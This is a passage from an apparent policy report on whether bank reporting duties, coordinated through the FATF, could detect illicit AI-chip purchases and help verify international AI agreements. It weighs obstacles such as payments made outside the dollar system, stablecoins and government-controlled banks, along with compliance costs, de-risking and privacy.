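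Such a group could have considerable practical power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that US chip controls already depend on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan could join this group, but it would have little say in two of the other routes because it is not a UN member and is not on the FATF's list of members. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on dual-use goods, would be a poor place to start because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

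The countries most willing to join may not be the ones where buyers keep their accounts. In the known chip cases, much of the money came from or through companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Hong Kong and mainland China. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands required reports and those places didn't, the banks that hold information on the buyers would still have no duty to report.

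### When the suspect's own banks have to report

The FATF decides by consensus, so many of the interested governments could block a change. China, Hong Kong and the United States are members. So are Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, four of the five countries singled out in the November 2026 US export rule. Russia has been suspended since February 2023 and presumably can't block an FATF decision, though it still has its Security Council veto.

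China has sometimes cooperated with the FATF. A Chinese official, Xiangmin Liu, became its president in 2019 (FATF, 2019). China also joined the consensus in October 2020, when the FATF told countries to assess their proliferation-financing risk, but that revision covered only sanctions China had already voted for in the Security Council. By supporting a rule to enforce American chip controls, China would instead be helping to enforce restrictions aimed at itself.

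Even with China's agreement, the reports might not reach anyone who would act on them. Suppose an agreement limits AI chips and the Chinese government secretly buys 20,000 over the limit for a state laboratory. A state-owned bank pays a Chinese distributor in yuan. If the bank reports the payment, the report goes to China's financial intelligence unit, which is part of the central bank and answers to the government that ordered the purchase. A foreign government could not simply ask the bank for the records, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

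The same problem would arise in the United States. If the American government secretly supported a project above the limit, an American bank would send its report to FinCEN, which is part of the Treasury, and China could not know that the report existed. An FATF evaluation would not solve this, because it happens only once every several years and depends largely on what the government tells the assessors.

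A duty on banks can therefore detect buyers whom their own government wants to stop, or buyers whose payments pass through a country that wants to stop them. It cannot verify that a government is keeping its promise if that government controls both the buyer and the bank. An agreement could reduce this weakness by requiring copies of the banks' reports to be sent to an international body, but a dishonest government could order its banks not to file them.

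Foreign payment records might still help after a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a verifier may have to decide whether the cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a government was behind a company's violation. A Singapore bank's record of a Chinese ministry paying a reseller would be strong evidence of government involvement. The verifier could then ask for an explanation, demand a temporary pause at a data centre or impose partial penalties.

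However, penalties work badly against large countries. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, but Russia was still not on the list in October 2026. Foreign banks are even less likely to stop doing business with China or the United States over a report about chips.

### Payments outside the dollar

American authorities see many foreign deals because buyers pay in dollars and the money passes through New York. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia could instead pay in yuan through CIPS, China's system for clearing cross-border yuan payments. The Chinese and Malaysian banks would have records, but an American bank might have none. American banks might also have no record of sales of chips that have already reached China, because a local trader can sell them for yuan.

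The first purchase is harder to move out of the dollar system. Nvidia and the large server makers mostly sell to companies that pay in dollars or another major currency, and have no need to accept unusual forms of payment. A smuggler might collect yuan from customers, but would normally have to convert it before paying an American manufacturer. A reporting duty would cover that conversion if it took place at a bank in a participating country.

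Virtual assets create a similar problem. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Holders can send it to each other without a bank. The issuer can often freeze the token, but may know only the numbered address that holds it, not who owns it. The FATF was already discussing money-laundering risks from stablecoins in 2019.

Decentralised finance is even harder to supervise. It uses software on a blockchain to let people trade or lend tokens without a conventional financial company. FATF standards apply when a person or company controls the service or has sufficient influence over it. The FATF says this is often the case even for services described as decentralised. But 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not yet applied the standards to such services, and only two had licensed or registered any, according to a July 2026 FATF report described in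 Times of Oman's *FATF flags rising misuse of decentralised finance by criminals* (2026).

The FATF report attributes to North Korea two attacks on decentralised services in April 2026 that together yielded more than $570 million. At roughly $280,000 per server, the price in the EarthMade case, that would buy about 2,000 AI servers, or 16,000 chips. North Korea would still need a middleman to convert the tokens into money that a server maker would accept, as the payments company Evita allegedly did for its customers.

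Regulators could make some progress by focusing on the largest services, since the FATF estimates that the top 20 handle more than 70 percent of the activity. But a smuggler who sells from existing stock and accepts tokens might never need to convert them.

### What the duties would cost

Existing controls on financial crime are expensive, and their benefits are hard to measure. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), an account of a summit of officials, banks and researchers, puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while recorded confiscations remain small. The organisers did not verify these figures. Confiscation is only one purpose of the rules, but the summit also found that nobody measures how much crime they prevent, so supporters can't easily show that the benefit justifies the spending.

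A duty limited to AI servers would cost a tiny fraction of this. A broad duty to screen all payments for chip purchases could cost a lot more. Suppose a payment system handles half a million payments a day and its banks wrongly flag 1 percent of them. Examining those 5,000 false alarms a day, at half an hour each, would take more than 300 full-time employees. Banks could afford to employ them, but nearly all of their work would be wasted.

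If staff could not rule out one in five false alarms, they would also file about 250,000 extra reports over 250 working days. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators could study one by one. A few hundred reports on real smugglers would be hard to find among the 250,000 false alarms.

Heavy fines can make this worse by encouraging banks to report anything doubtful. Critics call this "crying wolf". The phrase appears in the title of an article on British suspicious activity reports that Fazzi (2026) cites in *Export Controls, Sanctions and Financial Intelligence*.

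The duties would also burden lawful buyers. A start-up in Kenya that wants ten AI servers might need to send almost $3 million abroad through a small local bank. That bank's correspondent in New York could decide that the payment was not worth the work of checking it. A large American cloud company would not have this problem. The start-up might rent chips from that company instead, which could suit an American bank but would leave Kenya with less computing capacity of its own.

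The risk is greatest in countries with few banking connections. The number of active correspondent relationships worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to SWIFT data published by central banks. Low profits and mergers, as well as financial-crime rules, account for some of the fall. In 2021, the FATF began a project on the unintended consequences of its standards, including de-risking. The coalition's summit report also links de-risking to uncertainty about the law, and a new duty with a vague definition of "AI chips" would add to that uncertainty.

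Reporting would also reduce privacy, particularly if banks had to report every large purchase. The reports could reveal when an AI company planned to expand, how much it was spending and who supplied it. A rival government could use that information to help its own companies. The draft agreement led by the United States and China acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Financial reports have leaked before, as in the FinCEN Files. Customers also usually can't challenge a confidential report because they don't know about it.

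### Ways to reduce the cost

Limiting the duty to large payments to known server sellers would remove much of the burden and spare most people in poorer countries, very few of whom buy several AI servers at once. Governments could limit the loss of privacy by deleting reports after a fixed period and forbidding their use for unrelated purposes such as tax investigations. Those limits would be harder to enforce once the reports were sent abroad.

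Banks could also monitor these purchases better if they shared information. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American financial institutions that voluntarily share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist activity. FinCEN's June 2026 guidance confirms that they may do so in real time, according to Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026). For example, two banks could discover that companies with different names were using the same internet address and paying the same server seller.

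Banks still may not share suspicious activity reports. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime found that financial institutions have other information they believe they can't share, though the law often allows them to share more than they assume. Exporting without a required licence is not by itself money laundering, although US law treats the proceeds of smuggling goods out of the country as money that can be laundered.

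The FATF's June 2026 plenary adopted reports urging better information sharing with the private sector, according to the US Treasury (2026), and the FATF plans to add such sharing to its standards. Members may find a general rule like this the easiest to accept, because China and the United States could both use it against fraud without agreeing about chips. Countries that wanted to watch for chip buyers would then already have a legal channel for sharing information about them.

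Anti-scam centres in Hong Kong and Singapore offer a working example of bank staff and police sitting together to stop stolen money before it leaves. Companies in both cities have also appeared in chip-smuggling cases, so the centres' staff and procedures are already in places where they might be useful. But the centres depend on victims complaining quickly, and for chips a seller or an export office would have to make the report.

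Banks already search well for names that governments supply, and those names would probably help the most. A government that learned of a suspicious buyer could share the name with a few close allies without waiting for a treaty.

The United States would be much more reluctant to share a suspected buyer's name with the buyer's own country. If American officials suspected a company with ties to the Chinese military, giving its name to China's financial intelligence unit could warn the company and reveal how they had found it. The officials might also be wrong, so the company would need a way to clear itself even if they couldn't show it all the evidence.
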